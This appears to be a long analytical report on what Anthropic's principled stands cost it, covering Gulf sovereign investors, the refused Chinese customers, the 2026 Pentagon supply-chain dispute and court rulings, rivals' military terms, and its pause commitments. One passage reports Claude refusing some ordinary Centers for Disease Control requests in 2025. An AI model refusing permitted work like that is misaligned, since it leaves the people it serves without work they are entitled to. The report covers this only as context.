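Two Gulf funds invested in Anthropic over the following year. One was the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, which manages more than $580 billion. The other was MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded in 2024 by the AI group G42 and the state fund Mubadala. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

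| Date | Total raised | Valuation afterwards | Gulf investors |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (as a co-leader), QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |

Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* confirms that QIA took part in all three rounds. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists MGX but not QIA among the significant investors in the May round, so QIA's contribution to that round may have been modest.

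Nobody has published how much either fund invested in total. Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* reported that QIA did not disclose the size of its first investment. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, about as much as Anthropic says it gave up in Chinese revenue.

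A later figure suggests that MGX invested more than that. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reported that MGX had gained about $20 billion from Anthropic by the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. Anthropic valued itself at $1.4 trillion in the listing, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026). If MGX bought all its shares in February at the $380 billion valuation, they would have been worth about 3.7 times what it paid, and a $20 billion gain would imply an investment of about $7 billion. This estimate is very rough. It ignores dilution from new shares, and it would be higher if MGX bought mostly in May and lower if MGX bought earlier or if the $20 billion includes gains after trading began.

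### Did Anthropic need the Gulf's money?

With hindsight, Anthropic probably did not need money from MGX or QIA. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand. An MGX investment of $7 billion would be about 5% of the total raised. Unless QIA invested far more than anyone has suggested, Anthropic could have turned down both funds and still had most of its cash.

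QIA was also only one of more than 20 investors named in the September 2025 round. If Anthropic had excluded the Gulf funds, it might have had to sell shares at a somewhat lower price, but it would almost certainly still have raised capital.

In July 2025, Amodei could not count on the growth that would increase Anthropic's run rate about tenfold by the following May. Unspent cash can also be useful, because a supplier signing computing contracts as large as Anthropic's wants to see that the customer has money and backers who could provide more.

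This defence works better for the first investment than for the third. By May 2026 Anthropic had a run rate of $47 billion and was raising $65 billion from many of the world's largest investors, yet it again took money from both Gulf funds, though their capital was by then at most convenient. Anthropic's leaders may have stopped regarding it as a compromise, or they may have found it awkward to turn away a shareholder they had recently welcomed.

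### Why refuse the customers and accept the investors?

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic could do without the Chinese revenue, but its leaders thought it needed Gulf capital to stay competitive. If so, the company compromised its principles only when its leaders thought it needed the money, though they probably overestimated that need.

A more charitable explanation is that Chinese companies buying access to Claude get to use the technology, while Gulf funds buying shares get a financial return. Someone who mainly fears authoritarian governments acquiring powerful AI could refuse the customers and accept the investors without contradiction. Amodei's condition that the investments be purely financial fits this view.

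Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024, although a Saudi fund could have been just as passive an investor as QIA. By 2025 it needed more capital, which supports the simpler explanation that it accepted Gulf money because its needs had grown. The politics had also changed. American companies were moving into the Gulf, and OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia were planning a huge data-centre cluster in the UAE with G42. Anthropic may have accepted Gulf money partly because doing so no longer looked unusual.

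Anthropic's stock-market listing is another comparison, but a weak one. Banks turned away institutional investors from mainland China and Hong Kong, who would also have been passive shareholders. But Kommersant, citing Bloomberg, reports that several of the banks gave American arms-export rules as their reason, and that SpaceX's listing had a similar exclusion. Investors wanted about six times as many shares as were offered, so the exclusion cost Anthropic nothing.

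### Commercial and political interests in the China rule

The China rule also served Anthropic's commercial interests. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba develop their own AI models. If one of them used Claude's answers to train a rival model, Anthropic could lose much more than the customer had paid. Refusing to supply a competitor is ordinary business caution, and Anthropic listed competition among its published reasons for the rule.

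But commercial caution doesn't explain why the rule is so broad. Anthropic could have barred only AI developers, but it also barred Chinese-owned retailers, game studios and manufacturers, which had no obvious use for a distilled model.

Politics may account for some of that breadth. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate committee that December that access to advanced chips was the biggest controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic would have been in an awkward position if it had argued for keeping chips from Chinese companies while selling them Claude. The rule made Anthropic's lobbying more credible, and stricter chip controls would also hold back some of its competitors.

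Amodei may well believe that what is good for Anthropic here is also good for democracy, so none of this means he was insincere. As with CVS and tobacco, the rule is likely to last because self-interest and principle overlap, but that overlap also makes it poor evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for a principle.

### How much influence did the Gulf funds get?

The Gulf investors appear to have got very little formal power. Because the founders have voting control, a Gulf fund with a small stake could not overrule them or choose the board. EnterpriseAM describes MGX as a neutral investor that backs all the major AI companies, and MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. A fund with stakes in several rivals has less reason to interfere in any one of them.

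Those other stakes also give MGX leverage that doesn't depend on votes, because it can easily put its next billion into a competitor. A company that expects to raise money again has a reason not to offend such an investor, and Anthropic went back to investors twice within nine months of first taking Qatari money. There is no public sign that either fund has asked for anything, but such influence would be hard to see, since it might consist only of Anthropic's leaders deciding not to criticise a government.

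The listing has weakened that leverage, because Anthropic can now raise money from the public. It has also greatly increased the downside that Amodei admitted in his memo. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reported that the shares began trading as a UAE delegation sought closer ties with American companies. If Varghese's figure is right, one Abu Dhabi investment company has gained at least 20 times as much from Anthropic as Anthropic gave up by turning away Chinese-owned customers.

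## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in 2026

The US government had far more power to hurt Anthropic than the Chinese-owned companies it turned away in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, two days after Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had threatened the company's leaders with consequences for refusing. He carried out much of the threat, and the two sides were still in court in November.

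### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a mostly undisputed history. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

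Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

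In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never had in mind, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

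Relations got worse in January. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The Pentagon also learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

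On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the limits. That would mean treating Anthropic as essential to national security, although the supply-chain label would mark it as a danger.

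Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, two military contractors that are also its largest shareholders and major suppliers of its computing capacity.

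Hegseth signed the formal designation afterwards, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before. Anthropic was still trying to sell to the Pentagon after refusing its terms. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

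### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the country defends itself. The same argument supports Google's military work. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses it disliked, the military's powers would depend on the consciences of its software vendors. A vendor with different politics might forbid something that Anthropic's admirers would want the military to do, such as defending a particular ally. The appeals court that later ruled for the Pentagon took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

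A supplier's restrictions can also make an operation fail. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. Claude had already rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the company had acted in bad faith, but the same delay in wartime could lead to deaths.

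Future models pose a harder problem because nobody can fully inspect what a large AI model has learned. Anthropic trains each new version itself, so it could build its own scruples into the next one without the Pentagon noticing. The Pentagon can't avoid this by keeping an old version, because it would fall behind. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today".

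The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic was demanding a veto over things that nobody planned to do, but the Pentagon would also have given up little by agreeing to both exceptions. The practical question was who would decide what counted as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. For example, the government can lawfully buy some kinds of data about Americans in bulk, which a company might call mass surveillance but a government lawyer would not.

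The operational worry is weaker for models the Pentagon has already installed. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found no evidence against Anthropic's account that it can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the model is running on a military system. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before approving it. Testing might still miss a tendency that appears only in unusual situations, but that is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than others.

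These arguments give the Pentagon good reasons to buy from someone else, but they are much weaker reasons for the Treasury to stop using Claude or for an arms maker to keep it out of its payroll department. Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by saying that the case is not about forcing the Pentagon to do business with it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the designation on behalf of a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

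### What Anthropic stood to lose

The contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, while Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was between $14 billion and $20 billion at the height of the dispute.

Anthropic's executives described larger losses in sworn declarations. They said the company had expected more than $500 million in public-sector revenue and had lowered that forecast by $150 million. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that full enforcement of the government's measures would reduce revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients by 50% to 100%, and total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He gave no exact figure, so the table uses both $2 billion and $5 billion.

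| Possible loss in a year | Millions of dollars | Share of a $14 billion run rate | Share of a $20 billion run rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The contract's maximum value | 100 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Cut in expected public-sector revenue | 150 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| All expected public-sector revenue | 500 | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| "Multiple billions", taken as $2 billion | 2,000 | 14% | 10% |
| "Multiple billions", taken as $5 billion | 5,000 | 36% | 25% |

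Anthropic made these statements to convince judges that it was suffering serious harm, so it had a reason to choose high estimates. The executives risked prosecution if they lied, but they could give forecasts that leaned heavily towards the worst case without lying.

The losses Anthropic could identify by March were much smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. According to WIRED's account of the declarations, a financial company paused talks on a $15 million deal, and two others would not sign deals worth $80 million without the right to cancel at any time. Those $95 million in deals and the $150 million cut total $245 million, or 1.2% to 1.8% of the run rate. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the label meant for them, and most of the billions in Rao's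 estimate would have had to come from companies like these.

Nearly all the danger therefore came from retaliation. Even at $2 billion, the threatened loss was 20 times what the contract could bring in each year. Hegseth had also spelled out the threat in person, so Anthropic's leaders could not treat retaliation as unlikely, though they may have doubted he would carry it out.

Anthropic had raised $30 billion that same month, so it could have absorbed a $5 billion loss of revenue without running out of money. Losing Amazon and Google would have been harder to absorb, because cash can't quickly replace computing capacity on that scale when other developers are competing for it. A larger market share would not have helped either. If Hegseth had been able to enforce his announcement as he wrote it, Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier within months.

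### How much of the threat took effect

Within a week, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and several other federal agencies had begun to remove Claude. The Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Justice Department soon conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on all commercial activity. It also told the California court that military contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth never withdrew his announcement, and several law firms had advised contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon might well drop a supplier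 the Pentagon dislikes, even if the law doesn't require it.

On 26 March, less than four weeks after the president's order, Lin temporarily blocked that order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two supply-chain designations. Anthropic was challenging the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on their Pentagon work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the full sequence.

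Some parts of the government kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing Claude. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with unusual hacking ability, and gave several agencies access to it. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Government demand for Mythos thus protected Anthropic somewhat. This is a point in favour of staying at the frontier, though being among the best developers was enough without controlling the market.

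### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2011 defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
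| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Finding on why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Finding on notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
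| Result | Set the designation aside | Left the designation in place |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. Lin thought a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary trying to subvert anything. The 2018 law has broader language, and the D.C. majority read it broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean refusing to allow it. On that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model to deny a function, even if its motives are good. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

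CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, worries that the ruling lets the government use a law against foreign sabotage to force suppliers to accept its terms. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, similarly thought that Congress was worried about deliberate deception and did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked.

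The courts reviewed different government actions, which may explain their disagreement about free speech better than the statutes do. Lin reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's attempted boycott as well as a designation. Both announcements went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases and attacked Anthropic's politics and its "arrogance". Michael also wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision, and it gave the military more deference on national security.

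Michael's "very close" email can support either court's view. Lin thought the Pentagon would hardly be finishing a contract with a company it feared would commit sabotage. But the email also suggests that an agreed contract would have settled the matter, which fits the D.C. Circuit's view that the Pentagon cared about the term and not about Anthropic's opinions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling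 too.

### What happened to Anthropic's business

Consumers reacted first. TechCrunch reported that Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and Anthropic said daily sign-ups were breaking records. The app had already been climbing since a Super Bowl advertisement earlier in the month, so the dispute doesn't explain all of its rise.

Revenue also grew quickly. At an annual run rate of $14 billion to $20 billion, first-quarter revenue would have been $3.5 billion to $5 billion, leaving roughly $11 billion to $13 billion of the first half's $16.3 billion for the second quarter. The May funding round valued Anthropic at about two and a half times its February valuation, so any concerns investors had about the dispute did not keep them from investing.

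Most of this growth must have had causes other than the refusal. Anthropic's run rate had already been growing by about 19% a month between August 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would have reached roughly $25 billion by May instead of $47 billion, so the acceleration added about $22 billion a year. Accounting for that would take more than 90 million new subscribers paying $20 a month. Businesses were the more likely source, and they were mainly buying more because the product had become more useful to them, especially for writing software. Some of them may have trusted Anthropic more after the refusal, but nobody has measured how many.

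Growth slowed in the third quarter. The dispute is an unlikely cause, because it had been going on for months and the D.C. Circuit didn't rule until five days before the quarter ended. Competition is a better explanation, since rivals had released strong new models and customers could switch easily.

The growth is also weak evidence of what the full punishment would have done. The government cited Anthropic's rising revenue to argue that the label had not hurt the company's reputation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave this argument little weight because the figures dated from after Lin had blocked most of the measures. That seems right, since Anthropic faced the broad ban for about four weeks and then a much narrower one for several months.

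Even so, this is better evidence against the strict claim about dominance than any of the earlier cases. Anthropic had strong rivals, its customer could replace it, and it knew the customer meant to retaliate. It refused anyway and was still at the frontier nine months later. Nine months is a short time, though, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling may still harm it further. A company in a country with weaker courts might not have lasted as long, whatever its market share.

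The refusal probably brought other benefits beyond revenue. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the refusal raised the company's standing among people it might want to hire. The refusal didn't mean that Anthropic would keep every earlier commitment, since it rewrote its safety policy that same month.

### The June order

Anthropic had another serious problem with the government that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Constantin notes that developers in India lost access overnight.

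No public evidence connects the order with the Pentagon dispute, although the timing makes retaliation easy to suspect. Both models had advanced hacking abilities, which gave the government a separate reason for concern. The government also asked OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. Officials would have had little reason to do this if they had only wanted to punish Anthropic.

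The order does show how hard it is to put an upper limit on the harm a refusal might do to a company. If a company falls out with a government, neither it nor outsiders can be sure which later decisions on export rules, investigations or data-centre permits would otherwise have gone differently.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI once had a much broader rule against military work than Anthropic's two exceptions. Until January 2024, its usage policy banned "military and warfare" applications. The Intercept reported at the time that OpenAI had removed those words but kept a ban on developing weapons.

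OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The agreement allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI listed three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and involve employees with security clearances.

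Critics objected that the contract based these limits largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. Within days OpenAI revised the agreement to bar the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

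In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He had an obvious interest in thinking so, and the comparison favors Anthropic less than he implied. Anthropic could not monitor whether the Pentagon respected its two exceptions, while a developer that runs its own filters in the cloud might notice a forbidden use and block it. But OpenAI's approach works only if the company disagrees with the Pentagon when it matters, under a contract that allows any lawful use. Outsiders have seen only part of that contract, so they can't tell what would happen in such a disagreement.

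Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work the same week Anthropic refused, and announced no comparable exceptions. Google reached its own classified agreement in April.

If market power made companies more willing to refuse, OpenAI should have been the most likely to refuse. It had a stronger claim to market dominance than Anthropic because of ChatGPT, and the Pentagon's money mattered little to either company. OpenAI would say that it got the protections it wanted and so had nothing to refuse. But it also signed after seeing what happened to Anthropic that afternoon. Bot Mutiny reports Henderson's warning that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

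The Pentagon had little trouble finding replacements. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. In June, a presidential memo barred suppliers from disabling or changing a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. Whether the military uses AI for the two purposes Anthropic ruled out now depends on the law, the Pentagon's own policies and the terms that other developers accepted.

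## Promises to pause or hold back a model

A developer that holds back a model gives up all the sales it would have brought in, whereas one that turns away a single customer can still sell to everyone else. Rivals can also use the time to catch up. If the nearest rival is three months behind and keeps working, a six-week pause halves the developer's lead, and a four-month pause puts the developer a month behind, however much cash it has.

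How much a developer loses also depends on what it stops doing. If it stops training its next model, it falls behind its competitors. If it finishes a model but doesn't release it to the public, it loses revenue and perhaps customers, but its engineers can still use the model to build the next one. Cash can cover the lost revenue, but it is much less useful for catching up with competitors.

### LaMDA and the first Claude

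When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to general use. At a company meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Dean replied that Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo reported that they argued mistakes would hurt Google more than they would hurt a start-up with little to lose.

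Google's executives also feared that a chatbot would damage search advertising worth more than $200 billion, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives the user less reason to click on anything. A dominant company gains less from a new product than a newcomer does because some of the new sales replace its own, which economists call the replacement effect. Google's dominance in search therefore encouraged restraint, but partly for commercial rather than ethical reasons.

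Google's restraint ended once a rival had a popular product. Its management declared a "code red" less than a month after ChatGPT appeared, and in February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). According to TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, waiting now risked losing the market, while ChatGPT was drawing the criticism that Google had feared.

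Google lost the chance to be first, and ChatGPT still leads in consumer use. Google had waited to avoid harming its reputation, but Bard's rushed debut harmed it anyway. Even so, Google kept its main business and remained highly profitable.

According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, the company had about 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei decided not to release it. He has since said he feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to make such systems safe. ChatGPT's release started one within months anyway, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, as NDTV recounts.

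Amodei called the decision to hold back Claude "very commercially expensive" in a February 2026 interview, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). The head start it gave OpenAI may have been worth a great deal. But a chatbot from a little-known company of 50 people might not have caught on as ChatGPT did, so nobody can reliably estimate the loss.

Google had far more wealth and market power than Anthropic, but both companies held back a chatbot while nobody else offered the public a comparable one, and both released one within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Competition from ChatGPT probably explains that timing better than either company's finances do.

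### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic put this kind of restraint in writing in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. It promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

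Anthropic divided the safeguards into numbered levels, defining the early ones in detail and leaving the later ones largely undefined. It activated the third level in May 2025, at what Anthropic (2026) calls reasonable cost. The promise to pause was therefore vaguest for more powerful models, which might require a pause even though the earlier ones did not.

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it calls these public goals rather than hard commitments.

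It still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable". This means roughly that the models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that they have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument about its own safeguards. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them.

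The first condition will rarely hold. Amodei writes that the leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic has in effect promised to pause alone only if it becomes dominant in capability for a while. This gives the weaker claim about dominance some support, because a safety-minded developer's own rules make a large lead a condition for a costly pause. But Anthropic chose what to promise, and its choice doesn't prove that a company with a smaller lead couldn't afford to pause.

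In an April revision, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances. In a July revision, it specified that it would not count a model as having sped up AI research enough if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The July version was still current in early December.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

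Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the company says, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

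Anthropic gave three further reasons. The first was that its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. The second was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security services.

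The argument about ambiguous tests is the weakest of these. Anthropic had handled uncertain cases by applying the stricter safeguards, so it could have kept the promise and continued to do so. The point about impossible safeguards is more serious, since it implies that keeping the promise might have meant stopping for years. But the promise to pause only matters when safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while reckless rivals go on, "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise because of a disadvantage it expected but had not yet experienced.

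Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. That criticism applies more to the industry than to Anthropic, whose chief executive publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI.

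Anthropic can fairly reply that it publicly announced the change before the promise came due. Keeping the old wording while quietly lowering its standards would have been less honest, even if it looked more consistent. Still, people who had relied on the promise when they joined, funded or defended the company had no say in the decision.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Both later left themselves room to respond to rivals, OpenAI in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

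| Developer | How rivals' behaviour matters | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | The clause sets none |
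| Anthropic, since February 2026 | It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are equally careful | It may choose to pause in other cases |

OpenAI sets requirements and lists the conditions for relaxing them, while Anthropic is free to proceed unless certain listed conditions restrict it. OpenAI's version appears stronger as written, because OpenAI could change its requirements only after a rival had released something dangerous, and it would have to admit the change. But OpenAI would also judge whether it had met its own conditions.

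Anthropic's old promise also had an exception. From October 2024, a footnote to its policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. The February 2026 rewrite was therefore a smaller change than dropping an absolute promise would have been.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, about six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. No rule required Anthropic to withhold it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It also gave access to several government agencies.

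The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The model had extra safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Three days after the release, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, so most customers had to wait until July for lasting access.

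Any lost revenue is hard to find in Anthropic's results. The company took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter, according to Martin Cid Magazine, and its half-year total implies about $11.5 billion in the second, when the restriction was in force for most of the quarter. Sales more than doubled without a general release of its best model, Mythos. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, so it could serve customers of its other models with some of the capacity Mythos would have needed.

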